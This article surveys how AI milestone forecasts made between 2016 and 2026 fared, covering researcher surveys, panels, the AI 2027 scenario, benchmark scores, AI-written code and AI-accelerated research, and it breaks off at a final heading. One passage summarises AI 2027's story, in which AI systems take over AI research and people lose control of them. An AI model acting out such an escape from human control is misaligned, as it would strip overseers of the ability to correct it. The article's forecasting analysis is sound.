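# AI milestones that arrived later than forecast or remain unmet, 2021 to 2026

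## What was forecast, and the milestones that came early

An AI milestone is a specified achievement by an AI system that an observer can judge as reached or not, such as winning a particular game or driving paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Researchers, professional forecasters and company executives predict dates for such milestones, and many of those dates fell between 2021 and 2026. AI systems reached many of the milestones, especially in mathematics and programming, years before almost anyone had expected. They reached others late, or had still not reached them by December 2026.

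Much of the recent progress in AI relies on large language models. These are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numerical settings, that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train the model further through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure marks each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever tended to earn good marks. This is easiest where a computer can do the marking, as with a sum that has a known answer or a program that can be tested. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input, for instance by running code, reading the error message and trying again. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

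### Four kinds of forecast

The longest record of forecasts comes from surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace, who leads a small research project on the future of AI, has run four surveys of people who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Respondents estimate when AI will have a 50% chance of being able to do each task on a list (the median forecast date). A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose.

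*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reported that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years sooner than the date given in the 2022 survey. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 survey's forecasts about seven years later and found that six milestones had come before the median date and six after, roughly the split that good forecasts should produce. The 2022 forecasts did far worse, with nine milestones coming early and none late, and eight of the nine falling outside the range that respondents had been 90% sure of. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the 2022 survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

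Panels survey the same people repeatedly, so they can show how those people's views change. The main one here is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. It began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also records a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

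The institute first reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would eventually pick that scenario as the closest match to events, not the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed this out in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

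A scenario is a forecast written as a dated story. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over AI research, their abilities surge as a result, and people lose control of them or come close to it. The story follows the course the group thought most likely, but their median date, by which they gave such a future even odds of arriving, was later than the date in the story. Benjamin Todd notes this difference, which matters when scoring the forecast, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he examined, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the story.

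Company leaders' public statements are usually the boldest and least precise forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. A month earlier, Elon Musk, who leads Tesla and the AI company xAI, wrote that AI would probably exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, estimating in August 2025 that an AI would have all the cognitive abilities of a person in five to ten years. Executives have good reason to sound confident because they need to raise money, but they also see new models months before anyone else. The great majority of LEAP's forecasts predicted far less progress than these leaders did, yet Todd found the leaders only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026.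 His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took between six and 18 months. Experts, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest off.

### Three milestones that came early

FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Its first three tiers contain about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. When it launched in late 2024, the best score was 2%. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author worked on a harder fourth tier, describes a feeling at the time that the problems would remain out of reach for years and that machines would not score above 5%. Within months they were scoring 10 to 25%.

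In August 2025 Todd joined the LEAP panel and forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was also too low. He expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

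Todd gives two reasons for the error. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. He had also misread how steady progress changes benchmark scores. Low scores tend to multiply, so going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects a score of 10% to rise by only two points, to 12%, will fall further behind with each step.

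Some forecasts for FrontierMath were accurate, however, so whether a milestone came early depends a good deal on whose forecast is used. The AI Digest asked its readers to predict scores for the end of 2025, and the median of the 421 answers was 40%. Epoch AI reviewed the answers and reported an actual score of 40.7%. The respondents were mostly junior people in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Some answered after OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was still higher than the one Todd gave, months later, for the end of 2026.

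AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics decades earlier than forecast. According to Alexander's tables, the surveyed researchers' median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066 in 2016 and 2037 in 2022. The December 2024 question was about a harder task, solving a long-unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

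On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. The proof starts from a fluid at rest, applies a smooth force, and constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

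OpenAI set groups of agents to work on different versions of the problem, some looking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The company then moved its effort to Navier–Stokes, shared the most useful ideas between groups, and had an answer 88 hours after the first agents started. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. Rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

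The agents built on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out how to stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. The two mathematicians lacked a version in which the force driving the fluid stayed smooth, and the agents supplied it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the official problem comes in several versions, and that OpenAI's proof covers those with an outside force, whereas most people who speak of "the Navier-Stokes problem" mean the ones without. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said three days after the announcement that the problem "has apparently been settled".

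On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day. The median forecast date was 2054, so the proof came about 28 years early.

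The remaining case, which is closer, concerns the length of task an AI system can complete. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The survey was still open when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

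METR published that figure on 8 May, but Anthropic had released the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* in early April, before the panel's questions went out. So a model with roughly the ability that forecasters expected for December already existed in April. Its 3 hours and 6 minutes beat the public's median forecast and fell 18 minutes short of the experts'. That shortfall matters little, because more than seven months of the year remained. By October, Todd judged that his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

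### The milestones that broke the pattern

In all these cases, a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because answers there can be checked, and developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest round of tests, which looked for this difference. METR had models design new AI evaluations and asked its own staff to score them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. This is suggestive, but a checkable answer cannot be the whole explanation. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real faults in Python programs, is also marked automatically, yet the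 AI Digest's readers expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025 and the actual score was 80.9%.

Results outside the benchmarks are more mixed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July. Large effects on economic output and employment had not appeared by October, but most forecasters had not expected them to. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, argues that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The revenue growth is evidence against his view, while the many missed dates support it. Some of those dates were for ordinary tasks. In 2016, for example, researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021.

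The candidates for late or unmet milestones are agents that do long jobs alone, reliable use of ordinary software through the screen, driverless taxis and trucks, household robots, the replacement of radiologists and other professionals, and company-wide gains from generative AI. Some tasks in the researcher surveys, including laundry, are also candidates.

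## How to tell whether a milestone is late

Judging whether a milestone is late requires knowing what the forecaster predicted and by when. This means establishing the forecast's exact wording, then the threshold it sets, then whether its date is a deadline or a median, all before looking for evidence that the milestone was met. People who disagree about whether a forecast came true are often judging different forecasts.

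### Wording and thresholds

Forecasts from interviews and essays are often ambiguous, so a grader who knows the result may be tempted to pick the reading that gives the verdict they want. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the predictions in a 2024 essay, sensibly uses the meaning that a careful reader would have taken from the words at the time. Another safeguard is to write down the conditions for success in advance. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives such a condition beside each prediction.

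A written condition can still test something other than what was forecast. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. The Ledger counts this forecast as met only if, by about 2021, the number of radiologists or the demand for them had fallen. But software could outperform radiologists for years before any hospital employed fewer of them.

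The Ledger's condition sets a different threshold from Hinton's words. Four thresholds recur in AI forecasts, and folding laundry shows how far apart they are:

- Shown once: a robot folds a shirt, perhaps in a video that took many attempts.
- Feasible, in the researcher surveys' sense: a leading lab could build a good enough laundry robot within a year.
- Deployed: customers have robots that fold their laundry, outside any test or demonstration.
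- Widely adopted: a large share of households use one regularly.

A feasibility milestone is the hardest kind to judge, because a lab can meet it without building anything. Deployment and adoption are easier to observe, but they also depend on prices, laws and habits. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 companies would be advertising agents that operate a computer, but would struggle to find many users for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and it did struggle to find users. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, count the prediction as correct in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Someone who had forecast wide adoption would have to count the same product as a miss.

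### Deadlines and medians

A deadline is the date by which a forecaster says something will happen, while a median is the date by which they give it a 50% chance of happening. About half of a well-calibrated forecaster's milestones will still be unmet on their median dates, so a single unmet median is not by itself an error.

A miss is more surprising when the forecaster was more certain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland gave it 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. If no such system exists in 2035, both 50% dates will have passed, but the miss will count more heavily against Kokotajlo's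 forecast, which gave such a long delay at most a 10% chance.

Several misses are stronger evidence than one. If the median dates of ten independent forecasts have passed, the chance that a well-calibrated forecaster has missed eight or more is about 5%. But AI milestones are not independent, because they rely on the same researchers, chips and methods, so one mistaken assumption can make a whole list late.

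The date of grading also matters, because a milestone can't be counted as late until its forecast date has passed, even though early arrivals can be counted as soon as they happen. Scott Alexander graded the 2022 researcher survey about a year after it closed, when most of its forecast dates were still in the future, which helps explain why he found no late milestones.

### Three ways to measure lateness

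Slip is the time from the forecast date to the date the milestone was met, or to the present date if it is still unmet. A milestone forecast for 2022 and unmet in 2026 has slipped by four years so far. Four years is a large error for a forecast made six years ahead, but a small one for a forecast made forty years ahead.

The slip ratio is the time from a forecast to the milestone's arrival, or to the present if it is still unmet, divided by the time the forecaster allowed. A forecaster who said in 2016 that something would happen by 2022 allowed six years. If it is still unmet in 2026, ten years have passed, so the ratio is at least 10/6, or about 1.7, and will keep rising until the milestone arrives. For a milestone that has been met, a ratio below 1 means it came early. In December 2024, surveyed researchers allowed about 30 years for AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem. OpenAI's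 Navier–Stokes proof came less than two years later, a ratio of about 0.06.

When progress can be measured on a scale, such as a test score, the pace multiplier can show whether a milestone is running late before it arrives. The multiplier is actual progress divided by predicted progress over the same period. A value of 1 means that progress matches the forecast, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. If progress is steady, the multiplier is the inverse of the slip ratio, because a milestone takes twice as long to reach at half the predicted speed.

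SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 bug-fixing problems, shows how much the multiplier depends on which numbers are used. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 percentage points. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual best score at 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That gain of 2.5 points is about 0.19 times the forecast gain.

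*Checking in on AI-2027* reports a score of 80% for the same model in August 2025 and 82% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September, which would make the forecast nearly right. The difference is probably due to the number of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, scored about 73% with one attempt at each problem and about 80% with several attempts in parallel. Either kind of score is legitimate, but the starting and final scores have to be of the same kind.

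The AI Digest survey also had a problem with its starting score. It first listed the best score as 55%, then updated this to 71.7% several weeks later, after OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI found that some respondents had still reasoned from the lower figure.

| Forecast | Starting score | Predicted score | Actual score | Simple pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, for mid-2025 | 72% | 85% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
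| The same, using the higher score for Opus 4.1 | 72% | 85% | 80% | 0.62 |
| AI Digest survey, for the end of 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| The same, starting from o3's score | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |

All four rows are below 1, so progress on this benchmark was slower than forecast in 2025 whichever row is used. The 0.19 figure covers only a few months, so one model release more or less makes a big difference to it. By mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was describing SWE-bench as saturated, meaning that models had come about as close to a perfect score as its flawed questions allow. Models therefore reached the forecast 85% about a year late at most.

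### Grading *AI 2027* as a whole

Lifland and Kokotajlo define their multiplier the same way. In February 2026 they reported that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

The 65% comes from grouping the 15 predictions into categories and averaging the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. According to a footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the two did this because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they thought less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. Counting each prediction equally would have made their own forecast look better, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

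Even a single prediction could have two scores. METR's 80% time horizon for coding tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the group's published graph, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 could see only the graph, so the lower number is fairer under the careful-reader rule.

In the scenario, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, takes all of 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it later still, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

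In July 2026 they raised the total to about 75%, and in August they put it between 70% and 90%. Some of the improvement was real, since revenue at the leading AI companies, for example, had grown faster than the scenario predicted. But they had also stopped counting older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. The 65% and the 70–90% are therefore not directly comparable.

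### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said he thought that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected programmers to keep deciding what to build, how to design it and whether it was secure. His forecast was about how much of the code AI would write, not whether programmers would be out of work by September.

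Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The natural reading is everyone's, and on that reading he was wrong. DX, a company that measures the productivity of software teams, asks developers at more than 500 organisations what share of their merged code (code accepted into a team's shared codebase) AI wrote. For the first quarter of 2026, about a year after the forecast, DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at 30%* puts the average at roughly a third of what Amodei predicted. These are developers' own estimates, but the true share would have to be about three times higher for the forecast to be right. The AI Forecast Ledger also marks the forecast as missed.

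The charitable reading is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. In October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" there and at some of its customers, then added, when pressed, that it held on many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputed this. Based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, it estimated that AI was writing about half of the company's merged lines, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If single-use scripts were also counted, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

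Redwood also treated the forecast as a probability, reading "three to six months" as suggesting a median of about four and a half months and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six. Redwood itself expected the milestone to take nine to 15 months, arriving between December 2025 and June 2026.

Later evidence mostly supports that estimate. In January, Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny had not written any code for more than two months. Cherny is only one engineer, though, and an enthusiastic one who runs Anthropic's coding product. In May, Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the code merged across the company, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is probably an undercount, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining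 lines. The company's leaders had put the share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experiments. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) repeated the 90% figure in its coverage of Anthropic's stock-market filing.

The AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code therefore probably reached 90% between May and October 2026, eight to 13 months after Amodei's six-month window ended. That delay is short, but he had allowed so little time that his slip ratio is between 2.3 and 3.2, worse than that of the 2016 forecaster whose 2022 milestone is still unmet. His prediction about "essentially all" of the code is harder to mark wrong, because he said only that it *may* happen.

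### How much AI speeds up AI research

The story of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this speed-up as behind the scenario, with a pace of only 17%. The blog Second Thoughts took the number to mean that the speed-up was 17% of what they had predicted, but the two replied in the comments that this was a misreading. They had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the speed-up had started from a lower level but had grown at about the expected rate.

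Suppose forecasters believe that AI already makes research 20% faster and expect this to reach 40% in a year. They later conclude that the true figures were 5% at the start and 25% at the end. The speed-up grew by 20 points, as predicted. But it grew by only 5 points if measured from the original estimate of 20%, which gives a pace multiplier of 0.25 (5 divided by 20).

Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and estimates of it vary widely. For coding alone, the August update cites a METR study that found developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this was too low because the developers who gained most from AI were less willing to take part. The update also cites a survey in which Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of two times as fast.

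Better evidence arrived in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They all now expected AI that could replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

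The verdict went from behind to ahead in nine months, but the two grades measure slightly different things. The February grade was for the speed-up of software research, while the November figure is for the pace of AI progress as a whole, which is harder to raise because it also depends on computing power. The November figure also comes from a single company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI's share were still 80%, its contribution would then be about 1.3 times, and the five-month lead could shrink or disappear.

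Outsiders cannot easily check which figure is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. "Ahead" is the better guess as of December 2026, but it is much less certain than the verdict on SWE-bench Verified, whose scores anyone can look up.

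## Survey tasks that AI researchers expected by 2026

The surveys asked AI researchers for numerical forecasts, years in advance, about tasks with written definitions. By December 2026, the median forecast dates for 21 tasks in the 2016 survey had passed. Twelve of those tasks are clearly done. Most of the other nine are hard to judge despite the written definitions, largely because of how the surveys work.

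### Who answered

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and her co-authors sent a survey to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21% replied and that most respondents worked in universities. Those who did not reply were somewhat more senior and more often cited. This difference probably matters little, since neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI.

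AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences. In October 2023 it widened the pool to six conferences and journals and offered $50 for a response. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported a 15% response rate. They also found that respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the wider pool is unlikely to explain changes between surveys. The fourth survey followed in December 2024. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Its organisers reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, so much of it cannot be compared directly with the others.

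The 2016 list had 32 tasks, ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The later surveys kept all 32 with small wording changes, and the 2023 list had 39. To keep the survey short, each respondent saw only four tasks, chosen at random. Each task received about 250 answers in 2023, but only 24 to 52 in 2016. The StarCraft forecast discussed below comes from 24 people.

Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could build a system for it within a year. The instructions, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), told them to ignore whether any lab would want to build one.

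### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three probabilities for a task, each paired with a number of years. For example, a respondent might give a task a 10% chance of being feasible within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. The analysts turned those three points into a smooth curve that gives a probability for every year.

The curve belongs to the gamma family of distributions. It rises from zero towards 100% and has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches in time. The analysts fitted the curve to the respondent's three points by choosing the two numbers that minimised the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave for year tᵢ and F(tᵢ) is the curve's value for that year.

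They then averaged all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The survey's median date for the task is the year in which this average reaches 50%. This is different from the date the middle respondent gave, and it can be a date that hardly any respondent would have chosen.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and pointed out that a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot generally pass through three points. When the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two of the points and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The difference is only ten percentage points, but it reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

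When Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points, the overall forecasts barely moved. How the forecasts are averaged matters more. A simple average changes little when a low forecast becomes more extreme. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, while forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, even though the lower forecast is ten times smaller. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% and 1.0%. It fails here because many respondents' curves are so close to 0 or 100% in any given year that a single one determines the result. Adamczewski used the median curve instead, but said he had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

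### Asking for a year or for a probability

The researchers phrased the questions in two ways. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions are logically equivalent, and the respondents were split at random, so the two groups' answers should have agreed.

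One task in the survey was to beat the best players of the board game Go after training on no more games than they had played. DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey. According to the survey, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. Meeting the task's limit therefore meant cutting AlphaGo's practice by a factor of about 2,000.

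Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 8.5 years, or about the end of 2024. Those asked for the probability within ten years gave a median of 10%. Linear interpolation between the first group's answers implies a chance of about 55% within ten years.

The survey's combined median for Go is 17.6 years, or early 2034, but this date averages very different answers from two groups. By a rough calculation from each group's median answers, the people asked for a year thought the task about 83% likely to be feasible by then, and the people asked for a probability thought it about 21% likely, which gives an average of 52%.

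The gap is almost as wide for phone banking. People asked to name a year thought there was a 90% chance that AI could match human phone staff within ten years, while people asked for a probability said 40%. If AI still cannot do this, the first group was seriously wrong, but the result is consistent with the second group's estimate.

AI Impacts found that asking people for a probability rather than a year produced later forecasts for most of the tasks and occupations. Assembling LEGO and transcribing speech were among the exceptions, with slightly more optimistic forecasts from the people asked for a probability. The people asked for a year gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least even odds within ten years, while those asked for a probability gave only 16 tasks such odds. The combined method gives 20, the number the 2017 paper reports.

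The way the question was asked still affected forecasts in 2023. Respondents asked for a year gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years among those asked for a probability. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they do not know which question produces more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally.

The ten years covered by the 2016 survey have passed, so the two groups' forecasts can in principle be compared with what happened. Adding up each group's median probabilities roughly estimates how many of the 32 tasks it expected to be feasible by mid-2026. The total is about 13 for respondents asked for a probability and 18 or 19 for those asked for a year. The number of tasks that labs have clearly achieved is consistent with the lower figure, but if most of the doubtful cases are also feasible, the higher figure is closer.

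### What fell due by the end of 2026

Twenty tasks had combined medians of ten years or less, including two with a median of exactly ten. One more task, explaining a game program's moves, was expected by August 2026, which brings the total to 21.

Language, speech and image models can do ten of the twelve completed tasks. They can translate as well as an untrained bilingual, transcribe accented speech in a noisy room, read a passage aloud like a voice actor, answer three kinds of factual question, write a good school history essay, write a sorting program in Python, group unfamiliar images and recognise an object from a single picture. The other two tasks are games. Respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by early 2020, and in 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. They expected AI to outperform professional testers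 on all Atari games by about 2025, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the standard set.

The table below lists seven of the remaining nine tasks, plus two that were due by 2026 only according to respondents who were asked to name a year. Forecast dates are counted from June 2016.

| Task | Combined median | Even chance, asked for a year | Chance within ten years, asked for a probability | Status in December 2026 |
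|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 years (mid-2019) | 4 years | 90% | Late: humans were still ahead around the due date |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 6 years (mid-2022) | 5 years | 70% | Undecided: the main attempt came close but did not use video |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than any in training | 6.2 years (2022) | 5 years | 50% | Undecided: language models have made the question ambiguous |
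| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 6.6 years (early 2023) | 5 years | 40% | Undecided: the standard test allows two hours |
| Phone banking as good as human staff | 8.2 years (2024) | 6 years | 40% | Undecided: needs a direct comparison with staff |
| Translate speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | 10 years (mid-2026) | 10 years | 30% | Undecided: an artificial restriction |
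| Explain any game program's moves to a layman | 10.2 years (August 2026) | 10 years | 30% | Undecided, probably feasible |
| Play an unfamiliar computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 12.4 years (late 2028) | 10 years | 25% | Not yet due on the combined median |
| Beat the best Go players after a human's number of games | 17.6 years (early 2034) | 8.5 years | 10% | Not yet due on the combined median |

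In the 2023 survey, the median date for every task in the table was no later than 2033. The other two overdue tasks, folding laundry (expected in early 2022) and assembling LEGO (expected in late 2024), are physical. The truck driving question was about an occupation, and the median answer was ten years in both groups, with a combined date of 2027.

### The game tasks

The Angry Birds forecast is the clearest miss. Players of the game use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and the survey specified new levels so that a program could not memorise the answers. This was one of the forecasts researchers were surest of, and those asked for a year gave it a 90% chance within six years. The survey question mentions an annual Angry Birds competition for AI programs at a major AI conference, where human players were still beating the best entrants around 2019. The survey's definition still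 leaves some room for doubt, because the entrants were mostly university teams and a lab with DeepMind's resources might have managed it in a year if it had wanted to.

DeepMind worked on StarCraft II, a war game in which players manage an economy and an army in real time and cannot see most of what their opponents are doing. In 2019 its program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The survey's task was harder because it required a program to win half its games against the very best players and to work from video of the screen. AlphaStar instead received a list of units and their properties from the game's software, so it did not have to recognise them by sight. DeepMind moved on to other problems after publishing its results.

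The lab came close to the milestone more than two years before the due date, then stopped. The published results don't settle whether the task was feasible on time. The missing part may have been routine engineering, but vision has often caused trouble in other fields.

Agent57 needed vastly more practice at the Atari games than any person. The survey also included a fast-learning task, which was to beat human novices at half the games after only 20 minutes of play. Researchers who work on fast learning settled on a different limit, about two hours. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the human reference score on the median game in that test. The longer limit, six times the survey's, made the test easier, but the reference scores came from a professional tester, who was a stronger opponent than a novice. Nobody can say which difference has the larger effect without running the survey's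 own test.

Go is similar, except that the published attempts are further from the target. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned only by playing itself. After about 4.9 million games, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. This cut the ratio of the program's practice to Lee's from 2,000 to about 100 in little more than a year, although using fewer games was not the main aim. Reducing the ratio to 1 would be a separate research project with little commercial value. Respondents asked to name a year expected this to be feasible by the end of 2024, so by their forecast it may be late. The combined forecast puts it more than seven years away.

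The unfamiliar-game task requires a program to play a randomly selected game, possibly a difficult one, about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play. The program may train on other games first, which suits today's general-purpose models far better than the specialised programs of 2016. But random selection is a demanding condition. A few successes on well-known games would not be enough, because guides to them may have been in the model's training data. The tester would need a fair sample of games that were absent from its training.

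### Explaining moves

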